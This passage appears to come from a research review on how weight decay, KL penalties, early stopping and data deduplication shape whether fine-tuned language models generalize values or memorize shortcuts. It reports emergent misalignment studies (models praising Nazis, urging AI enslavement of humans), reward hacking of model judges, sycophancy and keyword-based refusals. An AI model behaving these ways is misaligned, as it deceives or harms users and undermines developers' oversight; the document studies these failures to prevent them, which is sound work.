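All three solutions fit the data perfectly, and weight decay favors the keyword rule. The harm rule has a smaller weight decay penalty only when there are more than 450 exceptions, which takes more than 4,500 requests if exceptions remain at 10% of the data.

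Even this assumes that the model can judge harm perfectly. If its harm rule is wrong on 20% of requests, as in the earlier example, the model has to memorize more exceptions to it than to the keyword rule. Weight decay then favors the keyword rule however many requests of the same kind are added. If the data is balanced so that the keyword rule is wrong on half the requests, weight decay favors the harm rule once there are more than 1,500 requests.

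Very strong weight decay may stop a model from memorizing the exceptions without making it give up the shortcut. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found this in image classifiers in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They increased weight decay from 0.0001 to 1.0 on Waterbirds bird photographs and to 0.1 on CelebA portraits. They also compared ordinary training with a method that concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss.

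| Worst-group test accuracy (%) | Standard weight decay | Strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary training | 60.0 | 21.3 |
| Waterbirds, training on the worst group | 76.9 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, ordinary training | 41.1 | 37.8 |
| CelebA, training on the worst group | 41.1 | 86.7 |

With ordinary training on Waterbirds, strong weight decay reduced worst-group accuracy on the *training* data from 100% to 35.7%. The classifier memorized less, but it got the exceptions wrong instead of learning to recognize the bird. Its average test accuracy was still 95.7%. Strong weight decay helped a lot when the training method gave the exceptions priority. On the text dataset MultiNLI, it didn't help with either training method.

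*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of ordinary training. It argues that exceptions influence training more once a network has learned the shortcut, and that in capable models this may be enough to overcome the preference for simple features. In Bayat and colleagues' formal model, the network memorizes the exceptions instead of learning the core feature. The outcome probably depends on whether the core feature is easier to learn than the exceptions are to memorize.

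### Does alignment training meet the conditions for grokking?

Modular addition has an exact rule that gives one correct answer to every problem. A network doesn't always find such a rule, even in arithmetic. Power and colleagues' networks never generalized on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, even when they trained on 95% of the table. Judgments about harm are much less exact. People disagree about borderline requests, and a model has to memorize any label that its rule doesn't predict. But a pretrained model may already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and could then adopt a rule about harm more easily than a network trained from scratch.

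The training data must also cover every part of the rule. *Grokking Explained* (2025) found that including only a few examples of one subclass could cause delayed generalization, but leaving the subclass out prevented it. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), researchers trained a network of about 10 million parameters on arithmetic but held out 40 problems that combined 5 and 7. After 1.5 million steps, the network solved about 98% of the familiar kinds of problems and none of those 40. In safety training, if every harmful request in the data contains a sensitive word, longer training is unlikely to teach the model to refuse harmful requests that don't contain one.

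Grokking also needs long training after the network has fitted its data, with weight decay or something similar still acting on the weights. Published recipes for fine-tuning language models usually include neither. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023), which describes the Tulu 2 models, used two epochs of SFT and three of DPO, without weight decay in either stage. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) and *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026) each used one epoch of SFT and no weight decay, whereas Nanda and colleagues' network needed about 14,000 epochs to grok.

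Simply turning on weight decay would change little in such a short run. *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* trained on 50,000 examples in batches of 64, or about 780 steps, with a learning rate of at most 0.00001. With a decay strength of 0.1, a common choice in pretraining, an unused weight would shrink by less than 0.1% over the whole run. In the modular addition experiment, an unused weight shrank that much in a single step. RL doesn't necessarily make up for such weak decay, since the learning signal in refusal training can fade once nearly every response earns full reward.

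The absence of a simpler shortcut may be the hardest condition to meet. A developer could train for longer, raise weight decay and collect more data, but refusal datasets are full of sensitive words and stock phrases that predict the right response. Training for longer on such data could make a model rely on these shortcuts more consistently.

### Delayed generalization in language models

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) caused grokking outside arithmetic, in tasks with images, language and molecules, and also removed it from arithmetic tasks. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that grokking conflicts with the usual experience of large-scale training, where performance on new data closely tracks performance on the training data.

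Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten saved versions of the model from different points in a pretraining run that went through the data roughly once. They counted a passage as memorized when the model's loss on it had become low and stable, and they matched groups of passages with similar benchmark questions in mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge. In the four mathematics groups they plotted, performance on the questions rose after the loss on the passages had levelled off, and the delay was longer for material that the model had memorized later. Li and colleagues call this local grokking because different kinds of data went through the process at different times.

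OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. During the delay, it also came to process different passages in more similar ways, which could mean that it was replacing separate solutions with shared ones.

This is weaker evidence of a switch from memorizing to generalizing than the arithmetic experiments provide. A low loss doesn't show that the model memorized a passage in the counterfactual sense, and Li and colleagues note that the loss can become low before the model has seen the text. They also grouped the benchmark questions by when the model began to answer them correctly and consistently, so each group had to show a rise in accuracy at some point. Only the length of the delay is informative, and that depends on how well they matched the questions to the passages.

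Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled comparison in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They tested whether models preferred a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one, and separated the sentences by whether their key phrase had appeared in a given stretch of the pretraining data. For five grammatical phenomena, the models generalized to phrases absent from that stretch only after a delay. Grammar has fairly exact rules, so it is closer to modular addition than judgments about harm are.

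### The studies closest to values

No published study appears to have tested whether a language model can grok a value or a refusal policy. Such a study would train models with different strengths of weight decay on examples of conduct, and continue training long after they had fitted every example. It would then test them in situations where the value and the likely shortcuts lead to different actions.

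In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing weight decay itself. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different strengths of weight decay. Stronger decay reduced the gap between loss on training text and loss on new text, a sign of less overfitting. They then fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and between 300 and 2,000 safety examples, and scored how harmful the responses to 100 harmful prompts were. After fine-tuning, models pretrained with more than the usual decay strength of 0.1 generally did better on safety, reasoning and language tasks.

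The improvement in safety may not come from a better grasp of harm, since the safety test contained only harmful prompts and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The experiment reduced overfitting to the pretraining text, which is different from reducing memorization of the safety examples. The best weight decay may depend on how long a model trains. On reasoning tasks, it was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter but 0.3 for a model pretrained on 140.

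The idea of efficiency has a closer parallel in research on emergent misalignment. This is broad misbehavior that follows fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. For instance, a model trained to give bad medical advice may begin to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that a model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow task, but that general misbehavior is a more stable and efficient solution. According to the researchers' post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, the general solution has a lower loss on the training data, even after accounting for the size of the change to the weights. The researchers needed a KL penalty to get the narrow solution, and when they removed it and continued training, the model returned to the general one.

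A reply under the post suggests why. A narrowly misaligned model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and its loss rises sharply whenever it gets this wrong. A model that always misbehaves doesn't need to make that distinction. A broad disposition can therefore be easier to learn than a narrow one, even when the training examples come from a single subject. The same effect might help a developer who trains a model on good conduct, but only if a general concept of good conduct is an easier way to fit the examples than a surface cue, and these experiments tested only harmful data.

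## Limiting how far fine-tuning changes a model

Weight decay pulls a model's weights toward zero, regardless of what the model has already learned. Developers who fine-tune a model that already behaves fairly well often want to keep it close to where it started instead. They can stop training early, before the model fits its examples as closely as it could. They can lower the learning rate, so that each step changes the weights less. They can also add a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output probabilities diverge from those of a reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning. All three make it harder for the model to memorize individual examples, but also harder for it to learn other new behavior.

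### How the KL penalty works

With the penalty, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\big\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the usual task loss. The second is the KL divergence between the fine-tuned model *π_θ* and the reference model *π*_ref, averaged over a set of requests. With a larger *β*, a change in behavior has to reduce the task loss by more to offset its penalty.

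In RL, the task loss is the negative of the expected reward *r*, and the best solution *π*\* has a simple form. For any two responses to a request *x*,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose users ask for opinions on weak business plans. The reference model honestly criticizes the plans 10% of the time and flatters the user the other 90%. The developer gives honest criticism a reward of 1 and flattery a reward of 0.

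| *β* | Rewarded response after training (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23 |
| 0.5 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 86 |
| 0.1 | over 99.9 |

The right-hand column shows how often the trained model flatters when the reference model is honest 90% of the time but a faulty reward favors flattery. With *β* = 1, the penalty limits flattery to 23%, exactly as it limited honesty in the first case, because it keeps the trained model close to the reference model whether the reference model's behavior is good or bad.

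If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential equals 1 and the odds between them don't change, whatever the value of *β*. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, use this result to study automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted the correct answer and one particular wrong answer to each problem. Before RL, wrong answers made up an average of 12.8% per problem of the network's answers that the checker would accept. That share would stay the same at the optimum of the penalized objective.

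Without a penalty, the share depended on how many problems the same wrong answer was accepted on. When it was accepted on only one problem, the share fell to 2.5%, because training on the other problems taught the network to avoid that answer. When it was accepted on every problem, the share averaged 16.0%, and with a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points. Holding the network to its original mix of answers would have prevented both the improvement in the first case and the damage in the second.

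### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), they fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on 6,000 ordinary coding requests, each answered with insecure code that was not labeled as insecure. The fine-tuned GPT-4o then praised Nazis, said that AIs should enslave humans and suggested that a user poison her husband. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected group of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger group, while the original GPT-4o almost never did.

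Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, which Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe in *Conditional misalignment*. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it gave the same insecure code, but users had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in the original tests, so the insecure code alone can't explain the effect. The models seem to have generalized from what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it.

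Memorizing 6,000 pieces of code would not by itself lead a model to praise Nazis. The harm comes from generalizing too broadly, so a method can prevent it without reducing memorization. The method may even make the model's learning narrower, when a developer teaching good values wants it to be broader.

The rates are also hard to compare between studies. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) points out that the rates are sensitive to the small set of questions, the choice of judge (usually another language model) and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. Comparisons within a study are more informative than the absolute figures.

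### Stopping early and taking smaller steps

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested early stopping on 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, saving copies throughout training. A judge scored how each copy completed 240 open-ended sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". They counted a copy as misaligned if it scored significantly worse than the matching model trained on secure code.

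Only two of the 12 models became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more did so in one, for a total of seven misaligned runs. In five of these, a saved copy of the model had learned at least 90% of the final insecure-coding skill without becoming misaligned. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, that copy was saved at step 8 of 40. In the other two misaligned runs, the last copy that wasn't misaligned had learned 75% and 87% of the skill.

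OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide such intermediate copies, so Schreiber and Goldstein lowered the learning rate for GPT-4o to 3% of the default. The alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank from 2.38 to 0.56 points on a ten-point scale, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task.

Early stopping was much less useful when the training data gave reckless medical advice. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning 39% of the task, and none could keep 90% of the task skill without becoming misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein attribute this to the overlap between dangerous medical advice and test questions about safety and harm. After training on code, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B looked safe, but it behaved much like the fully trained one when given prompts designed to bring out bad behavior.

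In the insecure-code experiments, the broad change in behavior usually came after the model had learned most of the narrow task. If good behavior generalizes in the same order, stopping training early would produce a model that behaves well on the training task but hasn't yet generalized the value behind it. Schreiber and Goldstein didn't test this.

### Twenty-nine learning schedules

A developer might instead hope to fit the training data just as well but reach a solution that generalizes differently. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for such solutions by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different learning schedules (29, according to the conference abstract). A learning schedule sets how the learning rate changes during training. Some of the schedules lowered the rate smoothly, and others repeatedly raised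 it again, which can move a model from one solution to another.

They then looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower training loss also scored better for broad alignment. On the 24 questions from the original research, the largest gap in alignment score within such a pair was about 17 points out of 100. The largest gap fell to about 4 points with 200 general questions and about 2 with 320 questions about harm, so the 17-point gap was probably noise. In general, the better a run fitted the bad advice, the more broadly misaligned it was.

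This null result covers one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues note in their slides that the schedules may not have produced meaningfully different solutions. It still suggests that how thoroughly a model learns the bad advice matters more than the training path it takes. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* similarly reports that misalignment appears more readily when a model has learned the narrow behavior more reliably. Early stopping on insecure code may be an exception because a model can become competent at a task well before its training loss stops falling.

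### What a KL penalty prevents, and what it costs

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) tested a KL penalty with *β* = 0.1 on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, calculating the penalty on the fine-tuning examples themselves. The table gives the share of misaligned responses from Qwen2.5-7B to general questions and to new questions about the subject of the training data.

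| Misaligned responses (%) | General, no penalty | General, KL penalty | Same subject, no penalty | Same subject, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.01 | 0.38 | 51.60 | 25.69 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 | 2.21 | 22.73 | 8.73 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 | 1.58 | 51.73 | 35.77 |
| Security advice | 26.25 | 2.04 | 16.83 | 6.57 |

The penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment in every case. It also reduced how much the model learned about the task by 31% to 62%. The task in this experiment was harmful, but a company might have good reasons to teach a model something equally unusual.

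Kaczér and colleagues therefore also tested harmless tasks. One was to simplify algebra with the meanings of the arithmetic operators swapped. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from about zero to between 30% and 38%, depending on the version of the task. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. The penalty caused no such difficulty when the operators kept their usual meanings.

In RL on school mathematics, accuracy on new problems fell as the penalty grew. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 66.3% before training and 90.7% after training without a penalty. With *β* at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, it scored 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the strongest penalty removed the whole benefit of training.

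### Seven methods of selective generalization

A developer can reduce this drawback by calculating the penalty on data other than the task's, so that it doesn't directly oppose learning the task. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven methods that use a small set of alignment examples to preserve a model's behavior while it learns a task. The examples always covered only some of the situations in which the model might misbehave.

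The first experiment trained Qwen3-8B to give harmful medical advice and aimed to keep it aligned on other subjects with about 300 examples of helpful, harmless and honest answers. The second trained a small Gemma model to find greatest common divisors. In part of the data, users asked the assistant to confirm an answer they proposed, which was always correct. The model became better at mathematics but also more sycophantic, confirming false claims about other mathematics, capital cities and medicine even when it could give the right answer. The alignment examples for this experiment showed an assistant correcting users who were wrong about capital cities.

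| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing | Trains on the alignment examples along with the task | No gain in broad alignment after medical training; extra weight on the examples helped, but hurt the task |
| KL penalty | Keeps output probabilities on the alignment examples close to the original model's | One of the two best trade-offs in the medical experiment; promising against sycophancy |
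| DPO | Trains on pairs of aligned and misaligned answers | The other best trade-off in the medical experiment |
| Representation constraint | Keeps internal activations on the alignment examples close to the original model's | Promising against sycophancy |
| Gradient projection | Removes the part of each task update that lies along the gradient of the alignment examples | Best trade-off against sycophancy |
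| Safe LoRA | Restricts weight changes to directions associated with earlier alignment training | Worse than the other methods in the medical experiment; poor against sycophancy |
| O-LoRA | Learns the task and the alignment examples in separate directions | Poor in both |

No method removed the trade-off between learning the task and staying aligned. The results on sycophancy varied widely between training runs, so how the methods rank on it is uncertain.

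Mixing failed because the model overfitted the alignment examples, learning to respond well to them without staying aligned elsewhere. Memorization may have been part of the problem. Azarbal and colleagues show how this can happen in a simpler experiment. They taught a model to name a color based on the position of a point and a trigger word, then trained it on reversed colors for words about positive emotions. Its accuracy on every other category of word fell to zero. When they added correct examples with a single word from another category, such as one food, the model gave the right colors for that word but usually not for other foods. With five words, it began to recover on other words too, including some in categories it hadn't seen since the initial training.

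More varied alignment examples therefore seem to help. Azarbal and colleagues found the same in the medical experiment when they replaced their 300 examples with a more diverse safety dataset. Kaczér and colleagues had more success mixing in examples from the start of training. Adding 5% of varied, harmless conversations reduced misalignment after medical training from 19.75% to 4.42%. Misalignment fell to 1.48% when they left out refusals and chose conversations to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This was slightly better than the KL penalty, and the model still learned the narrow task. But in a 32-billion-parameter model, the penalty did better than the selected conversations on three of the four datasets.

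A fine-tuned model can rarely give misaligned answers to general questions but still give them often when a prompt resembles its training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations. It gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 25% when the prompt also asked it to write its answer as a Python string, as in a coding task. Training on the ordinary conversations had taught the model to use the prompt's format as a cue for when to behave well. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty, but one calculated only on ordinary conversations might leave the same problem, because it doesn't constrain the model's responses to coding prompts.

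### Dropout and flat minima

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is a standard way to reduce overfitting. Neither Kaczér and colleagues nor Schreiber and Goldstein used it, and no published trial seems to have tested whether it makes a trained value generalize better.

Researchers have begun to test flat-minimum training, which favors solutions that still work well after small changes to the weights. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply it to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what the developer wanted. Their method maximizes

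$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde{R}\big] - \gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J\big\|^2$$

Here *R̃* is the imperfect reward, *J* is its expected value under the model, *φ* is the model's weights, and *γ* sets the regularization strength. The second term penalizes solutions where a small change in the weights would change the expected reward a lot. Ackermann and colleagues argue that reward hacks often depend on such sharp peaks in the expected reward. For example, a language model acting as judge might give a wrong answer a high score only because of its formatting.

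In one experiment, a small model learned mathematics from the scores of such a judge. When it began to exploit the judge, its true performance collapsed and the size of the gradient rose. With gradient regularization, its true performance kept improving. The method also did better than a KL penalty in training on human preferences and in mathematics, without holding the model close to its original behavior.

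However, the theory allows a solution to be both flat and wrong. A rule that refuses every request containing "kill" might work just as well after small changes to the weights. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* also found general misbehavior more stable than narrow misbehavior, so a preference for flat solutions could conceivably make emergent misalignment worse. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) describes itself as the first use of one well-known flat-minimum method in language-model post-training, but it concerns reasoning, so this possibility remains untested.

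### Preserving conduct or improving it

The general questions in these experiments were new to the fine-tuned models, so the KL penalty improved conduct on new cases compared with fine-tuning without it. But even with the penalty, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers between 0.38% and 2.21% of the time after Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned it, up from 0.08% before. The penalty preserved most of the model's existing good conduct but did not improve on it. The same is true of early stopping and lower learning rates, which researchers tested by measuring how much damage they prevented.

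Research on other abilities supports this reading. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned language models on mathematics, science and tool use. Models that diverged less from the original, measured by KL divergence on the new task, lost less of their earlier abilities. A curve based on this divergence alone explained 71% of the variation in these losses. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link, with a correlation of 0.52.

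The protection also may not last. The model in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* stayed narrowly misaligned only while training included the KL penalty. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) penalized changes in internal features linked to misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with longer training despite the penalty.

Models trained with some of these penalties performed better on new cases than ordinarily trained models, but the tests measured skills rather than values. The KL penalty raised accuracy on new Faroese reading-comprehension questions from 41.6% to 44.6%. Gradient regularization improved models' performance in mathematics and the ratings another model gave their responses. These gains fit the idea that limiting overfitting can improve generalization when the developer's examples demonstrate the right skill.

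To show the same for a value, researchers would have to train a model, with and without a penalty, on good conduct it doesn't already display, then compare the two versions in situations unlike the training examples. The algebra experiment suggests that a KL penalty could do harm here, because the further a value is from the reference model's usual behavior, the more the penalty hinders learning it. The penalty could also favor a superficial version of the value, just as a penalty on departures from the base model can favor refusals that change only the first few words.

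## Duplicate, repeated and removed training examples

Early stopping, lower learning rates and KL penalties change how a model learns from a given set of examples. Developers can also change which examples the model sees and how often, by removing copies, training on the same data fewer times, or adding different examples. These three changes are easy to confuse because each can make a model see the same text less often.

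Suppose a dataset has 1,000 rows. One request appears in 100 of them, and 900 other requests appear once each. A developer trains a model on the dataset three times, with one update per row.

| Change | Distinct requests | Times the model sees the copied request | Times it sees each other request | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 901 | 300 | 3 | 3,000 |
| Remove the copies | 901 | 3 | 3 | 2,703 |
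| Train once instead of three times | 901 | 100 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Add 1,000 different requests | 1,901 | 300 | 3 | 6,000 |

Only new requests add variety to the training data, but they don't stop a request that appears a hundred times from counting a hundred times as much as one that appears once. That requires removing the copies. Experiments often hold the number of updates fixed, which makes the effects of variety and repetition hard to separate. For example, with 3,000 updates of one row each, doubling the dataset from 1,000 to 2,000 rows cuts the number of passes through the data from three to 1.5, so the model gets more variety and less repetition at once.

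### Finding exact and near copies

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, built one tool to find exact copies and another to find near copies. The first joins all the documents into one long string and sorts its suffixes, the stretches that run from any position to the end. Sorting puts suffixes that begin the same way next to each other. In "banana", for example, "ana" and "anana" are neighbors, which shows that "ana" occurs twice. When two documents shared at least 50 tokens in a row, the tool deleted the shared stretch from one of them.

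The second tool breaks each document into overlapping runs of five words and compares the two sets of runs, *A* and *B*:

$$s = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Comparing every pair of documents would take too long, so the tool uses MinHash, which estimates *s* from a short signature of each document. With Lee and colleagues' settings, the chance of flagging a pair is 1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰. This chance is over 99% when *s* is 0.8, about 30% when it is 0.7 and 0.04% when it is 0.5.

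These settings suit web pages better than short requests. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a Python script?" have four distinct five-word runs between them and share two, so *s* is only 0.5 and the tool would almost never flag them. Embeddings can catch such pairs. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, grouped prompts with an embedding similarity of at least 0.70 and kept one from each group. In safety data, a threshold that low might group "How do I kill a person?" with the Python questions, and keeping only one prompt from that group would remove the contrast that distinguishes a rule based on keywords from one based on harm.

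### Copies in pretraining data

Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web text. They trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on the original C4 and two deduplicated versions, then had each model write 100,000 texts without a prompt. They counted a generated token as copied if it was part of a 50-token sequence that also appeared in the training data.

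| Generated tokens that were copied (%) | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 1.93 | 1.57 |
| Near copies removed | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Removing duplicates from the training data cut verbatim memorization about tenfold, while training on the data a second time made much less difference. Models trained on the deduplicated data still memorized some text, and they copied more when prompted with text that had duplicates in the original data. Carlini and colleagues suggest that any deduplication method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies.

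The effect on generalization was much smaller. Smaller models trained on the three versions predicted new web text about equally well when it had no near copy in the training data. On Wikipedia text, removing exact repeats lowered the larger model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by almost 3 points.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, found that repeating a small part of the training data can seriously damage a model's performance. They drew 90% of the training text from unique documents and filled the other 10% with repeats of a small sample. When a model with 800 million parameters saw 0.1% of the data 100 times, it predicted new text about as well as a model half its size. Performance suffered little with fewer repeats, or with a much smaller sample repeated many more times. The damage was greatest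 around the point where the model began to memorize the sample. The researchers suspect that a sample of this size is small enough to memorize but large enough to use up much of the model's capacity.

They also tested whether a model could continue a paragraph that its prompt repeated several times, which requires the ability to copy text on any subject. With 3% repeated data at the most harmful number of repeats, copying worsened as much as if the model were three times smaller, while general prediction worsened as much as if it were at most 15% smaller. Memorization does seem to displace a general ability here, as the second claim of the hypothesis requires, but copying is far simpler than a value.

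Moderate repetition now looks fairly safe in pretraining. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which about four passes over a dataset were as useful as the same amount of new text, with diminishing returns after that. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that the harm from overfitting grows faster than the number of repeats, and more steeply for larger models and smaller datasets. According to *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026), OLMo 3's developers capped repetition at four to seven passes, depending on the kind of text.

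Developers who remove duplicates must still decide how many times to train on the remaining text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that small models trained on 100 million tokens did best after 59 passes, with or without further deduplication. The further deduplication slightly worsened the models' predictions, perhaps because the test text came from the less deduplicated version.

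### 128 passes over 400 examples

In SFT on reasoning, repeating a small set of examples many times can work much better than training once on a larger set. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained base models on long worked solutions and other reasoning examples written by stronger models. They fixed the number of updates at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. On two mathematics competitions and a test of graduate-level science, OLMo 3 7B scored 12 to 26 percentage points higher after 128 passes over 400 examples than after one pass over 51,200.

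The researchers measured memorization by token accuracy, the share of tokens in the training responses that the model's top prediction matches.

| Passes | Examples | OLMo 3 7B, test accuracy (%) | OLMo 3 7B, token accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B, test accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B, token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 17.2 | 75.7 | 8.4 | 76.6 |
| 4 | 12,800 | 27.6 | 84.1 | 21.8 | 88.5 |
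| 8 | 6,400 | 36.5 | 92.2 | 29.1 | 96.1 |
| 16 | 3,200 | 38.5 | 98.0 | 25.7 | 99.9 |
| 32 | 1,600 | 38.8 | 100.0 | 22.9 | 100.0 |
| 128 | 400 | 38.4 | 100.0 | 12.4 | 100.0 |

OLMo 3 stopped improving once it had memorized its examples almost completely. The smaller Qwen3 model peaked a little earlier and then lost most of its gain. While OLMo 3 was solving more new problems, its loss on new examples of the same kind as the training data rose substantially, which is overfitting by the standard measure.

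Much of the improvement came from the models finishing more of their responses. Each response was limited to 30,000 tokens, and a response that hits the limit usually has no final answer to mark. OLMo 3 finished 24% of its responses after one pass and 89% after 32. Its accuracy on the science test rose from 13% after one pass to 40% after 16, but among the responses it finished, accuracy was 43% after one pass and 41% after 16. The questions it finished answering may differ in difficulty between the two, but this suggests that repetition mostly taught the model to reach an answer.

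Kopiczko and colleagues also trained OLMo 3 only on solutions with wrong final answers. After 16 passes over 400 such solutions, it scored 40.0% on the 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 37.3% for a model trained on correct solutions. The wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, which could have made them more useful. The result also fits the researchers' suggestion that this training mainly draws out abilities the base model already has.

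A model can learn a habit, such as finishing its answers, from a few hundred examples that all share it. In safety data, that habit might be weighing harm, but it might also be opening with an apology, and repeating the examples could strengthen either one.

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, confirmed the benefit of repetition in Qwen3-14B. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, the model scored 61.7% on the 2024 competition after eight passes over about 2,500 examples, compared with 48.0% after one pass over about 20,000. Variety still helped when the examples were repeated. Eight passes over all 20,000, in larger batches, raised the score to 66.0%.

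The same kind of training made the models less safe, even though the data were entirely mathematical. Models trained on long reasoning gave more harmful responses than before, and their reasoning often justified helping, for example by calling a request educational. Such justifications appeared in 6.3% of responses to harmful requests before training, 31.0% after training on the same problems without the long reasoning, and 67.3% after training with it. A reasoning habit that generalizes well can therefore make a model behave worse, so the gains from repetition in mathematics are weak evidence about its effect on values.

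### Repeating a solution or repeating a problem

Kopiczko and colleagues' models that saw more repetition also saw fewer problems. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, separated the two by training three versions of Qwen3.5-9B on its own correct solutions to mathematics problems, with the same number of updates:

- The drilled model saw 579 solutions, one per problem, about eight times each.
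- The once-trained model saw 4,480 different solutions once each.
- The fresh-solution model saw the same 579 problems as often as the drilled model, but usually with a different solution each time.

All three models solved about 95% of new problems, the same as before training. Sheikh then trained them on ordinary instructions unrelated to mathematics, using either a low learning rate or three times that rate.

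| New problems solved (%) | After the mathematics training | After one pass of instructions | After 20 updates at the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 |
| Once-trained | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 |

The fresh-solution model trained on as few problems as the drilled one but kept its accuracy, so the damage came from repeating the same text. The drilled model hadn't lost the ability, because five updates on new mathematics solutions restored almost all of its accuracy. Repetition lowered accuracy in every version of the harsher test, by 12.6 to 61.1 points. A model that had seen each solution only about three times was still unharmed.

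This suggests that developers with few safety prompts could write a new response for each training pass instead of reusing one. RL does this automatically. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) describes an RL mathematics dataset with 100 copies of each of its 17,391 different prompts. These copies add less repetition than they would in SFT. But Sheikh tested only mathematics and arithmetic, and mostly an ability the model already had, so the result may not apply to a value the model doesn't yet hold.

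### Generalizing from memorized facts

Memorized material can also become useful later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) taught language models invented facts in two phases, with 100 facts for each of five relations. They first trained the models 20 times on sequences such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross", where [X] was a meaningless token standing for a relation. They then fine-tuned the models on some of these facts in ordinary language, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

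After the first phase, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the right name for 36% of ordinary questions. The second phase, a single pass over 50 facts per relation in one wording, raised accuracy to 76%, including on facts left out of that phase and on new wordings. Seven other models also improved substantially.

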